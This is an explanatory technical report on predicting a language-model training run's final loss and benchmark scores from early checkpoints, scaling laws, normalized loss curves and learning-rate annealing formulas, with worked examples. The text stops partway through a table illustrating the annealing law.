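# Predicting a Training Run's Final Capabilities from Early Checkpoints and Intermediate Loss

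## Loss, checkpoints and benchmark scores

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training one is slow and expensive. The run behind Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) used 8,192 GPUs to process 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its main phase alone. Developers would like to know before such a run ends what the finished model will be able to do. During the run they can track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, but they usually care about other measures, such as how many mathematics problems or programming tasks the model will get right. Forecasting a run's final capabilities means predicting those measures from the loss.

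### How loss works

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens before it. The training software then computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.11 if p was 0.9, 1.39 if p was 0.25, and 4.61 if p was 0.01. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly to lower the penalty.

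Loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of this penalty over many tokens. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 1.39 nats is a perplexity of 4, so the model's average uncertainty is that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two measures as equivalent and also describes a predictor as a compressor. An ideal code stores more probable tokens in fewer bits, with 2 bits for a token of probability 0.25, so a model with lower loss can compress the same text into a smaller file.

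Loss per token has an awkward property. It depends on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions, each of them harder, and so a higher loss per token on the same text. Bits per byte removes most of this problem by spreading the loss over the bytes of the original text:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

Dividing a loss in nats by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained on 96 gigabytes of web text, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes per token. A loss of 3 nats per token on that text would be 4.33 bits per token, or 1.03 bits per byte.

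Microsoft AI used bits per byte to compare six models with different tokenizers. On held-out code, the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.240 and the worst, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.259. On held-out mathematics, the same two models scored 0.379 and 0.428. A loss figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which text it was measured on. The worst model's score on code was only about 8% higher than the best model's, so a loss forecast has to be quite precise to distinguish one model from another.

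Loss also depends on whether the model has already seen the text. Validation loss is measured on text held out of training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) used smoothed training loss instead, which is reasonable when the model sees each passage only once. Current runs often repeat their best data, and a model can lower its training loss on repeated text by memorizing it. Microsoft's run went over its mathematics text 5.3 times on average.

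### The stages of a run

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers change it over the run according to a schedule. During warmup, the rate climbs from near zero to its peak. The main phase follows and uses most of the tokens. Lowering the rate towards the end, called annealing, reduces the loss further, so the loss measured mid-run can be a misleading guide to the final loss. Some schedules hold the rate steady until a final annealing stretch. Others, including Microsoft's, lower it gradually along a cosine curve throughout the main phase.

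The next stage, mid-training, comes late in training and continues next-token prediction on a different mix of data. In Microsoft's run, the share of science and mathematics rose from about 21% to 35%, code stayed near 55%, and everything else shrank to 10%. The model also learned to handle longer inputs.

| Stage of Microsoft AI's run | Tokens | Learning rate | Longest input (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
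| Warmup | about 12 billion | rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 16,384 |
| Main phase with annealing | 30 trillion, including warmup | falls to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16,384 |
| Mid-training, first part | 3.4 trillion | falls from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,536 |
| Mid-training, second part | 150 billion | constant at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 262,144 |

The stages so far produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a usable product through fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training software rewards good attempts. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models this way (for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety) and merged them into one. The scores that developers announce, such as the merged model's 97.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, are measured after post-training.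 Developers can also choose settings in the earlier stages to improve these final results. Microsoft AI stopped lowering the learning rate at a tenth of its peak, rather than the more common hundredth, because results after reinforcement learning were better.

### What a checkpoint can show

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, or parameters, saved during training. Developers keep checkpoints so that they can restart after a failure, and each one is also a working model that they can test. They can compute its validation loss on any text. They can also give it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and record the share it gets right. Or they can measure the weights themselves. For example, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, tracked the overall size of the weights in different parts of the network alongside loss and benchmark accuracy.

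Benchmarks are poorly suited to evaluating a half-trained model, and Microsoft AI lists several reasons. Many benchmarks require the model to write long answers, which is slow. Multiple-choice tests require the model to understand the format, which base models learn surprisingly late. One mathematics benchmark requires answers to be inside a particular typesetting command, and one programming benchmark mixes two conventions for line endings, so a model can lose points for reasons unrelated to mathematics or programming. The company instead guides its pretraining by loss on nearly 40 held-out collections, with code making up half of the weighted total.

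Loss is an average, so it can improve while a particular skill gets worse. Pythia is a family of small open models whose makers released checkpoints from throughout training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a task in which it must pick the right one of two names to finish a sentence. From step 1,000 to step 10,000, the model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.734 to 2.677, while its accuracy on the names first fell below the 50% expected from guessing and then recovered. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that the smallest Pythia model partly lost its internal mechanism for continuing repeated sequences late in training, with a score for that mechanism dropping from 0.93 to 0.36. These are tiny models and narrow skills, but they show that not every ability moves in step with the loss.

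### The basic scaling law

Forecasting from loss is possible because loss changes smoothly with the scale of training. Kaplan and colleagues showed this for language models over several orders of magnitude. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, doubling the number of parameters reduced loss by about 5%. Their simplest formulas set no positive lower limit on loss, although they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero.

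Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the form that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on limited data. The constants E, A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to finished runs.

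The fitting is more delicate than the formula suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, using a penalty that keeps a few odd runs from dominating. Since a search for five constants can get stuck in a poor answer, they started it from a grid of points (4,500 of them, going by the ranges in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which describes the grid's limits and spacing as entirely heuristic) and kept the best result. It still went wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a published figure and got clearly different constants. The original team then confirmed that its optimizer had stopped too early, because it averaged the penalties over runs when it should have summed them. The corrected law is:

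L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, to test their conclusions. For this model, the corrected law gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974 nats. The first term is the floor, which makes up more than nine tenths of the total. Doubling the training tokens would lower the loss by only 0.017 nats. The original constants give 1.921 nats, so switching between the two fits, which used largely the same runs, changes the predicted loss by three times as much as doubling the data would.

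The two founding papers also differed on how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended scaling both equally. The learning-rate schedule explains part of the difference. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that also attributes it to how the two teams counted parameters and tuned their small models.

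Developers often reduce the law to a single variable, compute. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, or if the developer always picks the best split, the law takes the form L(C) = E + A/C^a with new constants. For the best split, Lourie and colleagues derive an exponent of ab/(a + b), which is 0.178 with the corrected constants above. Bu and colleagues quote the law that Microsoft fitted in 2026 for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. That law's exponent is 0.177. Its floor is 0.696, far below 1.8172, but the two floors aren't directly comparable because they refer to different collections of text.

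### Three forecasts and the two-step route

People use "predicting a training run" for three different things.

Before a large run starts, a developer can forecast its final loss from smaller models. The developer trains a scaling ladder, a series of smaller models made by one recipe, then fits a law to their final losses and extrapolates to the planned size. Fitting a law to very small models needs care. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no visible law when they tried 4 hyperparameter settings (choices such as the learning rate) at each size, and needed 256 settings to get an accurate one.

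Kaplan and colleagues reported that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the loss after much longer training. In practice, forecasts mix this early history with evidence from smaller runs. After MAI-Base-2 had finished training, Bu and colleagues combined Microsoft's ladder and its published law with the first 3 of the large run's 95 checkpoints, all from before 23% of training, and estimated the final loss to within 0.3%. Much of the accuracy at the end point comes from Microsoft's law, so the result is stronger evidence about the curve's shape than about its final value.

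The 0.3% error applies to predicted loss, not to benchmark scores. Predicting a score from loss also requires a function that maps one to the other, fitted to models for which both are known. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On some tasks, models may stay at chance until the loss falls below a threshold. More encouragingly, Lourie and colleagues also cite a finding that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even across architectures, as long as the pretraining data is the same.

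The usual method for a run in progress joins the last two forecasts:

loss so far → final loss → benchmark score

The ladder's models help with both steps. They show the expected shape of the loss curve and, once tested on the benchmark, provide pairs of losses and scores for fitting the mapping. Any error in the predicted final loss carries over into the predicted score. Both steps cover only pretraining, so a forecast for the released model also needs an assumption about what post-training will add.

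### Who wants the forecast

Loss predictions are most immediately useful to the team watching the run. Microsoft AI saw several sudden spikes in loss early in training, mostly on code, when too many tokens were going to a few parts of the network. The loss came back down each time, and the team continued training without intervening. With an expected loss curve, a team can check whether a run has fully returned to the curve or settled somewhat above it. If it has settled above the curve, stopping early would save most of the budget.

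A larger use is choosing between recipes, because experiments now cost more in total than the final training run, according to work that Lourie and colleagues cite. Microsoft AI fits a scaling law to its current recipe's ladder of training runs, then uses it to work out how much compute that recipe would need to match a candidate recipe's loss. Dividing this by the compute the candidate used gives the efficiency gain, so a value of 1.3 means that the current recipe would need 30% more compute. One alternative network layout scored 1.03 when the team measured compute in arithmetic operations but 0.82 when it measured training time, and Microsoft AI kept its existing layout. The ranking of recipes matters more here than the exact loss, so a forecast that is off by the same amount for both candidates does no harm.

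In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models on one fixed set of its own code. Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued that developers should compare such figures with each other and use them to inform shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the losses for the independent evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Because every model was tested on the same code, the faster decline means that the models' ability to predict that code improved faster. Estimating how much more the newer models can do requires the second step.

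## Extrapolating the loss curve to the end of training

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known early demonstration that a developer can forecast the final loss of a very large run. OpenAI fitted a law relating loss to training compute, L(C) = E + A/C^a, to smaller models trained by the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of that run's results, and measured the loss on internal code excluded from training. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the fitted curve. However, the report shows the match only in a chart, and OpenAI published neither the constants nor the model's size, so nobody outside the company could check the calculation.

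### Forecasts published in advance

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, posts its forecasts before its runs finish. The largest model in its Delphi scaling ladder has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The team registered a forecast of that model's final loss based on smaller runs, using 1/300 of the compute the model needed. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual value.

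Marin's next large forecast was less accurate. The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, in this case 16 billion of 129 billion parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch. The run reached a lower loss, which *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts within 1% of the prediction. A 1% gap would be about 0.02, slightly more than the reduction in loss that the corrected Chinchilla law predicts from doubling Chinchilla's training data.

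The project then started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Open Athena, the organization behind Marin, announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that it had publicly predicted the model's result on Paloma, a standard benchmark. About two weeks into the run, Hall said it was lining up with the team's predictions. The ladder for this model had four sizes, from 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, and used about 1% of the final run's compute. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the team saw abnormal gradients in these small runs and added a penalty on the model's raw outputs to keep training from diverging.

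A scaling law fitted to finished runs predicts only the loss at the last step. A team 30% of the way through a run needs the shape of the whole curve to know what the loss should be now.

### How curves of different sizes coincide

Loss curves of small and large models look quite different when plotted together. The large model trains for longer, sits lower throughout and ends lower. In 2025 Qiu, Xiao and colleagues found that a simple rescaling removes nearly all of the difference, and called this scaling collapse. The rescaling has three steps:

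1. Replace the step count with x, the fraction of the run completed, so that every run goes from 0 to 1.
2. Subtract a fixed offset from every loss. Qiu and colleagues used the irreducible loss from a fitted scaling law.
3. Divide by the final loss, after subtracting the same offset from it, so that every curve ends at exactly 1.

As a formula:

normalized loss(x) = (L(x) − offset) / (L(1) − offset)

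The corrected Chinchilla law shows why the curves might coincide. Suppose the learning rate stays constant, so a run at its halfway point is equivalent to a finished run on half the data. Real schedules lower the learning rate, which adds a late drop in loss. Under the constant-rate assumption, the law gives the following losses for two models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with the law's floor of 1.8172 as the offset.

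| Fraction completed | Loss, 1 billion parameters | Loss, 70 billion parameters | Normalized, 1 billion | Normalized, 70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2.765 | 2.024 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 2.633 | 1.996 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 100% | 2.530 | 1.974 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second half of training, the small model's loss falls by 0.103 and the large model's by 0.022. After normalization, the two curves are within 1% of each other.

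If every model gets r tokens per parameter, the loss above the floor at fraction x of training is A/N^a + B/(xrN)^b for a model with N parameters. Dividing this by its value at x = 1 cancels N almost completely, because the exponents a and b are nearly equal (0.3478 and 0.3658). The resulting ratio depends mainly on x and r, so the number of tokens per parameter has to stay the same across the ladder.

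In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the normalized curves matched even more closely than this argument implies. They differed by less than the noise between two runs of the same model with different random seeds. However, the researchers trained small models on tasks such as predicting chess moves, and left out weight decay, which is standard in large runs and shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

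### The conditions for collapse

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras tested the idea in *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) on language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. They set the offset to zero, which aligned the curves best in their data, so their normalized loss is the current loss divided by the final loss. They found that three things determine the shape of the curve.

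The shape of the normalized loss curve depends partly on the number of training tokens per parameter. In one study, the normalized loss of models trained on more tokens per parameter dropped earlier and then stayed flat for longer. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, the curves for models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters roughly coincided, although the largest run used 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

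The shape of the learning-rate schedule also has to match, since the timing of annealing decides when the late drop comes.

The remaining condition concerns the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step before adding a new update, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Old updates gradually fade, so the weights are in effect a moving average of the updates from roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing that by the total number of steps T gives the optimizer's timescale as a share of the run:

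τ = 1/(ηλT)

With τ = 0.1, the average reaches back over about a tenth of training. A short timescale lets the model follow recent gradients quickly but leaves more noise in the weights. Annealing removes much of that noise, so more of the improvement comes late. Bergsma and colleagues separately varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size (the number of tokens per step) in 610-million-parameter models. Runs with the same τ had very similar curves, whichever setting they changed.

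Many model families break these conditions. Meta trained all its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, so the 7-billion-parameter model got ten times as many tokens per parameter as the 70-billion-parameter one. The timescale also varied, and the normalized curves do not line up. Bergsma and colleagues therefore trained a new family, Celerity, with five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters and three ratios of 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. The curves matched closely at 80 tokens per parameter. At 20, they differed slightly early in training, which the researchers attributed to warmup taking up a different share of each run.

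In the 234 band, the larger models' training loss fell below the reference curve late in training, while their loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections. A team watching only the training loss would have overestimated the models.

Bergsma and colleagues call collapse a signature of compute-efficient training because the best τ depends only on tokens per parameter, so a model family with well-chosen settings automatically meets the condition for collapse. Bu and colleagues later weakened this interpretation by scaling the learning rate and weight decay consistently from four starting points, only one of which was the best. The curves coincided in all four cases, most closely for the best settings. Collapse is therefore good evidence that a developer scaled the settings consistently, but weaker evidence that the settings were good to begin with.

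### Finding faults from the residuals

A developer with a reference curve can subtract it from the curve of a run in progress, and the differences, or residuals, should stay near zero. But normalizing the run's curve requires its final loss, which isn't known yet. Bergsma and colleagues considered extrapolating the final loss from smaller models, but in practice they chose the value that best aligned the run's curve with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training.

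This method was needed to find where a problem began in Celerity's 1.8-billion-parameter model in the band trained at 234 tokens per parameter. The smoothed training loss rose suddenly only after 90% of training, but comparison with the 500-million-parameter model's curve showed that the run had started to drift at around 60%. The whole run is about 420 billion tokens, so roughly 125 billion tokens passed before the problem was visible in the loss curve alone.

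The timing of the drift helped the team find the cause. It began 60% of the way through training, when the job had restarted on a different allocation of machines. A start at 90% would have suggested repetition in the late training data instead. The team measured how far runs with several batch sizes drifted from the reference, and traced the fault to a numerical error in the code that computes the loss. The error appeared only when the machines processed certain numbers of examples at a time. After the team fixed the code and restarted from before the drift, the new run followed the reference closely.

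This is one fault in one run, and the residuals were most clearly useful for showing when it began. The method would also miss a problem that raises the loss by a constant proportion from early on. The developer picks the final loss that gives the best alignment between 25% and 50%, so the run would look like a slightly worse model and leave no residual. Comparing the implied final loss with a forecast from the ladder would catch the problem.

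### Forecasting the final loss from part of a run

The same alignment gives a forecast of the final loss. Suppose a small model's loss 30% of the way through training was 1.10 times its final loss. If a large run with the same tokens per parameter, schedule and timescale has a loss of 2.42 at the same point, its final loss should be about 2.42/1.10 = 2.20. Bergsma and colleagues align a longer stretch of the curve instead of a single point, which averages out noise. An error in the reference curve still causes an error in the forecast. If the true ratio is 1.11, for example, the final loss will be 2.18.

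They used this to choose settings for large runs without finishing every candidate. For each candidate, a team needs the normalized curve for its schedule, timescale and tokens per parameter. The team can get this curve by training a small model under the same conditions, or from a formula that Bergsma and colleagues fitted to many runs of a 111-million-parameter model. It then trains each large candidate for part of its planned length, uses the curve to estimate the final loss, and continues training the candidate with the lowest estimate.

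In a test on weight decay, extrapolating the loss curve picked a setting with almost no increase in loss after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. A simpler method is to continue whichever run has the lowest loss so far, as the Falcon team did when choosing a learning rate. This worked early in the 3.3-billion-parameter test but failed in the smaller one. Runs with different timescales (τ) have differently shaped loss curves, which can cross, so the run with the lowest loss at 30% of training may not finish with the lowest loss. In a test that varied the batch size and adjusted weight decay to keep τ constant, the candidates stayed in the same order throughout, and comparing their losses at 25% of training was enough to find the best one.

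### One law for the whole curve

In November 2026 Bu and colleagues, at Meta, combined the two ingredients above. A scaling law fitted to the ladder gives the final loss, and the shared curve gives the path towards it:

L(x) = L_off + Φ(x) × (L_final − L_off), with L_final = E + A/C^a

Φ is the normalized curve, which equals 1 at the end of the run, and L_off is the offset. Once a developer knows Φ from small models, they can calculate the expected loss at every point of a run before it starts.

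They changed the earlier rescaling in two ways. They fit the offset to bring the curves as close together as possible, rather than fixing it at the irreducible loss or zero. They also measure training progress from a few hundred steps into the run, because the loss behaves differently before then. Those early steps make up a larger share of a small model's short run than of a large model's long one, so including them stretches the curves unequally.

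Fitting starts with a search for the offset and starting step that minimize the spread among the ladder's normalized curves. The average of those curves becomes Φ. Each run's whole history then yields an estimate of its final loss, and the scaling law is fitted to these estimates. According to the formula, the loss at any fixed fraction of training follows a power law in compute with the same exponent as the final loss, so a developer can use checkpoints from the middle of a run, as well as final losses, to estimate that exponent.

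To test this, Bu and colleagues fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters and forecast the validation loss of a 7-billion-parameter model. The forecast stayed within 0.5% of the actual loss along the curve, with an average error of 0.16%. The average error was 0.71% with Bergsma and colleagues' version of the rescaling and 1.06% with Qiu and colleagues' version, so the adjustments account for much of the accuracy. However, the extrapolation was short. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so the 7-billion-parameter run used only about 2.8 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

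They also applied the method to DataDecide, an open collection of small models trained on 25 different datasets. For one of those datasets, models of ten sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters fell on a common curve for each of 11 validation texts. The average deviation from the curve was between 0.31% and 1.32%, depending on the text, but the worst checkpoints were off by 3.5% to 6.9%. Bu and colleagues recommend the method only for models above about 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or 1 billion at 100, which would rule out nearly all of DataDecide.

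### The MAI-Base-2 test

Microsoft extrapolated much further for MAI-Base-2. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. Its ladder consists of five smaller models with an estimated 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters, all trained on 625 tokens per active parameter. Microsoft also repeated the training data about as many times for the small models as for the large one.

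Bu and colleagues took the runs' loss curves and the end-point law from material that Microsoft AI (2026) published on October 15. The law is:

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^(−0.177)

The compute C for MAI-Base-2 is 6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion, or about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Dividing by 10^22 gives 2,400, and 2,400^(−0.177) is 0.252. The predicted final loss is therefore 0.696 + 0.428 × 0.252 = 0.804. The same calculation for the smallest and largest runs in the ladder shows how far the law is being extrapolated.

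| Model | Active parameters | Compute | Loss above the floor | Predicted final loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest in the ladder | 0.7 billion | 1.8 × 10^21 | 0.578 | 1.27 |
| Largest in the ladder | 7 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 | 0.256 | 0.95 |
| MAI-Base-2 | 80 billion | 2.4 × 10^25 | 0.108 | 0.80 |

The last step in the table extrapolates across a factor of about 130 in compute. The three early checkpoints that Bu and colleagues added to the ladder's curves fall between about 20% and 23% of the way through the run, because the published history starts there. Over the remaining 92 checkpoints, the forecast was off by 0.34% on average and 0.68% at most.

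The error of under 0.3% in the final loss does not test the shared curve. At x = 1 the offset drops out of the formula and the forecast equals L_final, so the prediction of 0.804 comes entirely from Microsoft's law and does not depend on the three early checkpoints.

The value of that prediction depends on when Microsoft fitted its law, which is unclear from the public record. Bu and colleagues say that Microsoft supplied the law, but not whether it was fitted before or after the large run, or whether the fit included MAI-Base-2's own final loss. If Microsoft fitted the law to the ladder alone, an error under 0.3% across a factor of 130 is impressive, comparable to Marin's registered forecast for Delphi. If the fit included the final loss, close agreement is expected. Including it could make a large difference, because small changes in the exponent matter when extrapolating this far. With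 an exponent of 0.167 instead of 0.177 and the other constants unchanged, the predicted loss would be 0.813, an error of about 1.1%.

The forecast for the middle of the run is a fairer test of the shared curve, although it too relies on knowing where the curve ends. If MAI-Base-2's normalized curve resembled the Chinchilla example above, its loss fell by about 4% between the 25% mark and the end. An average error of 0.34% is good, at around a twelfth of that drop, but a forecast of no further improvement would also have been within about 4%.

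Bu and colleagues made their forecast after the run had finished and its losses were public. Nothing suggests that they tuned the method to the answer, but they chose the form of the curve and the number of early checkpoints, and the known result could have influenced those choices. Registering a forecast before the run ends removes that doubt. Even a 0.3% error in the predicted loss may lead to a serious error when a developer converts the loss into a benchmark score.

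### Benchmark scores on a shared curve

Bu and colleagues found that some benchmark results follow the same pattern as the loss. One such benchmark is LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires the wider context. They took the logarithm of the model's perplexity on these passages, which converts it to a loss, and fitted a power law to the final values. The normalized curves for different model sizes coincided, much as the ordinary loss curves had.

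HellaSwag is a harder case because its result is an accuracy. The model chooses the most plausible ending to a short description from four options, so guessing gives 25% and no model can exceed 100%. A power law has no such limits. Bu and colleagues therefore fitted it to a transformed score:

transformed accuracy = ln((accuracy − a) / (1 − accuracy))

Here a is the floor, about 0.25 for a four-way choice. An accuracy of 40% becomes −1.39 and one of 70% becomes 0.41. The transformed score can take any value, and a fixed change in it corresponds to a small change in accuracy near either limit and a larger one in between. After this step, the curves for different model sizes also coincided on HellaSwag and several other tests of reading and common sense. Each benchmark needs its own law and its own shared curve.

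This approach has the advantage of skipping the conversion from loss to score, but there is less evidence for it than for extrapolating loss. Bu and colleagues show that the curves match and the laws fit, but they report the forecast error for a larger model left out of the fit only for loss, not for benchmark scores. They also use benchmarks on which small models already improve gradually. If every model in the ladder scores at chance on a task, there is no curve to fit.

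### Changes that void the forecast

The method assumes that the large run is a scaled-up copy of the small ones. Some differences do little harm. Bu and colleagues got matching curves with two optimizers, with and without mixtures of experts, and with moderate variation in the network's ratio of width to depth, as long as each ladder used only one optimizer and one type of model. Other differences between the ladder and the large run make the shared curve, the end-point law or both unusable.

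| What differs in the large run | Effect on the forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Tokens per parameter | More tokens move the drop in loss earlier and flatten the rest of the curve |
| Shape of the learning-rate schedule | The late drop comes at a different point or has a different size |
| Optimizer, or its timescale τ | Improvement shifts between the early and late parts of the run |
| Number of experts, or experts used per token | The ratio of active to total parameters changes, so the ladder no longer has one consistent number of tokens per parameter |
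| Training data, or how often it repeats | The curve and the end-point law both need a new fit |

Extending a run can easily break several conditions at once. If a team likes its results 80% of the way through training and adds another 10 trillion tokens, it changes the tokens per parameter, the schedule and the optimizer's timescale. The run is then no longer 80% of the way through a training setup that the ladder covered.

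A developer can keep using the method by making the same change throughout the ladder, which takes time and compute. Marin had to do this when it moved from Delphi to mixtures of experts. According to Hall, the 129-billion-parameter run was theoretically 6.7 times as efficient as the Delphi recipe, so Delphi's law would have predicted too high a loss. Changes during the large run are harder to copy. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks two changes in the data mix and two increases in the maximum input length during pretraining of the 535-billion-parameter model, which finished on November 5, 2026. A reference curve from small models trained on one fixed mix would not have shown the jumps in loss that such changes can cause.

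## How the learning-rate schedule misleads mid-run readings

A shared curve from a scaling ladder already includes the effect of the learning-rate schedule, because every run in the ladder followed the same one. Results from a single checkpoint aren't corrected for the schedule, so if a team tests the checkpoint while the learning rate is still high, its loss will be higher and its benchmark scores lower than they would be after a short anneal.

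### Why a high learning rate hides progress

Each training step moves the weights in a direction computed from one batch of text, so the direction is partly noise. With a high learning rate, the steps are long and the weights keep overshooting. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compare the loss to a steep-sided valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. The weights bounce between the sides while drifting downstream. A checkpoint's loss is the river's height at that point plus the checkpoint's height above the river. A high learning rate speeds up the drift but keeps the weights higher up the sides. When the rate falls, the weights settle towards the river and the loss drops quickly, even though the weights have moved only a little further downstream.

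If the valley picture is right, the loss should dip along a straight line between two checkpoints saved at a constant high learning rate, because the line crosses the valley. Wen and colleagues found this dip in real language models. Between two checkpoints from the annealing phase, the loss fell steadily from the earlier to the later. A toy model they trained on pairs of tokens learned the nearly certain continuations at the high rate and got better at the uncertain ones during annealing. The valley remains a conjecture about large models, since the team's proofs assume it.

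### Checkpoints against completed runs

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured the schedule's effect on scores. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with a complete schedule, and took checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They tested all four on six language and common-sense benchmarks, then fine-tuned each on 100,000 question-and-answer examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, with either one attempt or 16.

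| Model | Six benchmarks, average | Level 1, one attempt | Level 1, any of 16 | Level 2, one attempt | Level 2, any of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full 20-billion run | 46.43% | 2.75% | 17.85% | 3.36% | 15.10% |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.07% | 2.52% | 11.44% | 1.90% | 12.64% |
| Full 40-billion run | 49.38% | 2.97% | 17.96% | 3.36% | 14.88% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.06% | 1.37% | 9.38% | 2.68% | 8.72% |

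The checkpoints are behind in every column, but by very different amounts. On the six benchmarks, the gap is about a third of a point. On Level 1 with 16 attempts, the 40-billion checkpoint solves about half as many problems as the full run. The one-attempt scores are too low to be very informative. Level 1 has 437 problems, so the difference between 2.75% and 2.52% is one problem (12 versus 11).

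The long run's checkpoints also showed the wrong trend. Between 20 and 40 billion tokens, their Level 1 score with 16 attempts fell from 11.44% to 9.38%, while the completed runs stayed at about 17.9%. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to two things the checkpoints lacked, the end of the learning-rate schedule and repetition of the data, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### The annealing law

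Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula for the loss at any step s of a run, whatever its schedule:

L(s) = L₀ + A/S1^α − C × S2

L₀ is the loss floor for this model and data. S1 is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, which roughly measures how far the weights have moved. At a constant learning rate, S1 is proportional to the number of steps, so the first two terms become an ordinary power law in training length.

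S2, the annealing area, measures how much the rate has come down and how long ago. It builds on a running quantity m, which starts at zero:

m at this step = λ × (m at the previous step) + (previous rate − current rate)

S2 is the sum of m over all steps so far. The decay factor λ accounts for the delay between a change in the learning rate and its effect on the loss. When Tissue and colleagues lowered the rate and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. They could not find the cause of this delay, which did not change when they gave the Adam optimizer a longer memory. They set λ to 0.999, so each cut in the rate adds to S2 mainly over the next thousand steps, roughly.

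A ten-step example shows both areas. One schedule stays at a learning rate of 1.0, and the other starts at 1.0 and falls by 0.1 at each step.

| Step | Constant rate | Decaying rate | m, decaying schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.399 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.599 |
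| 8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.698 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.797 |
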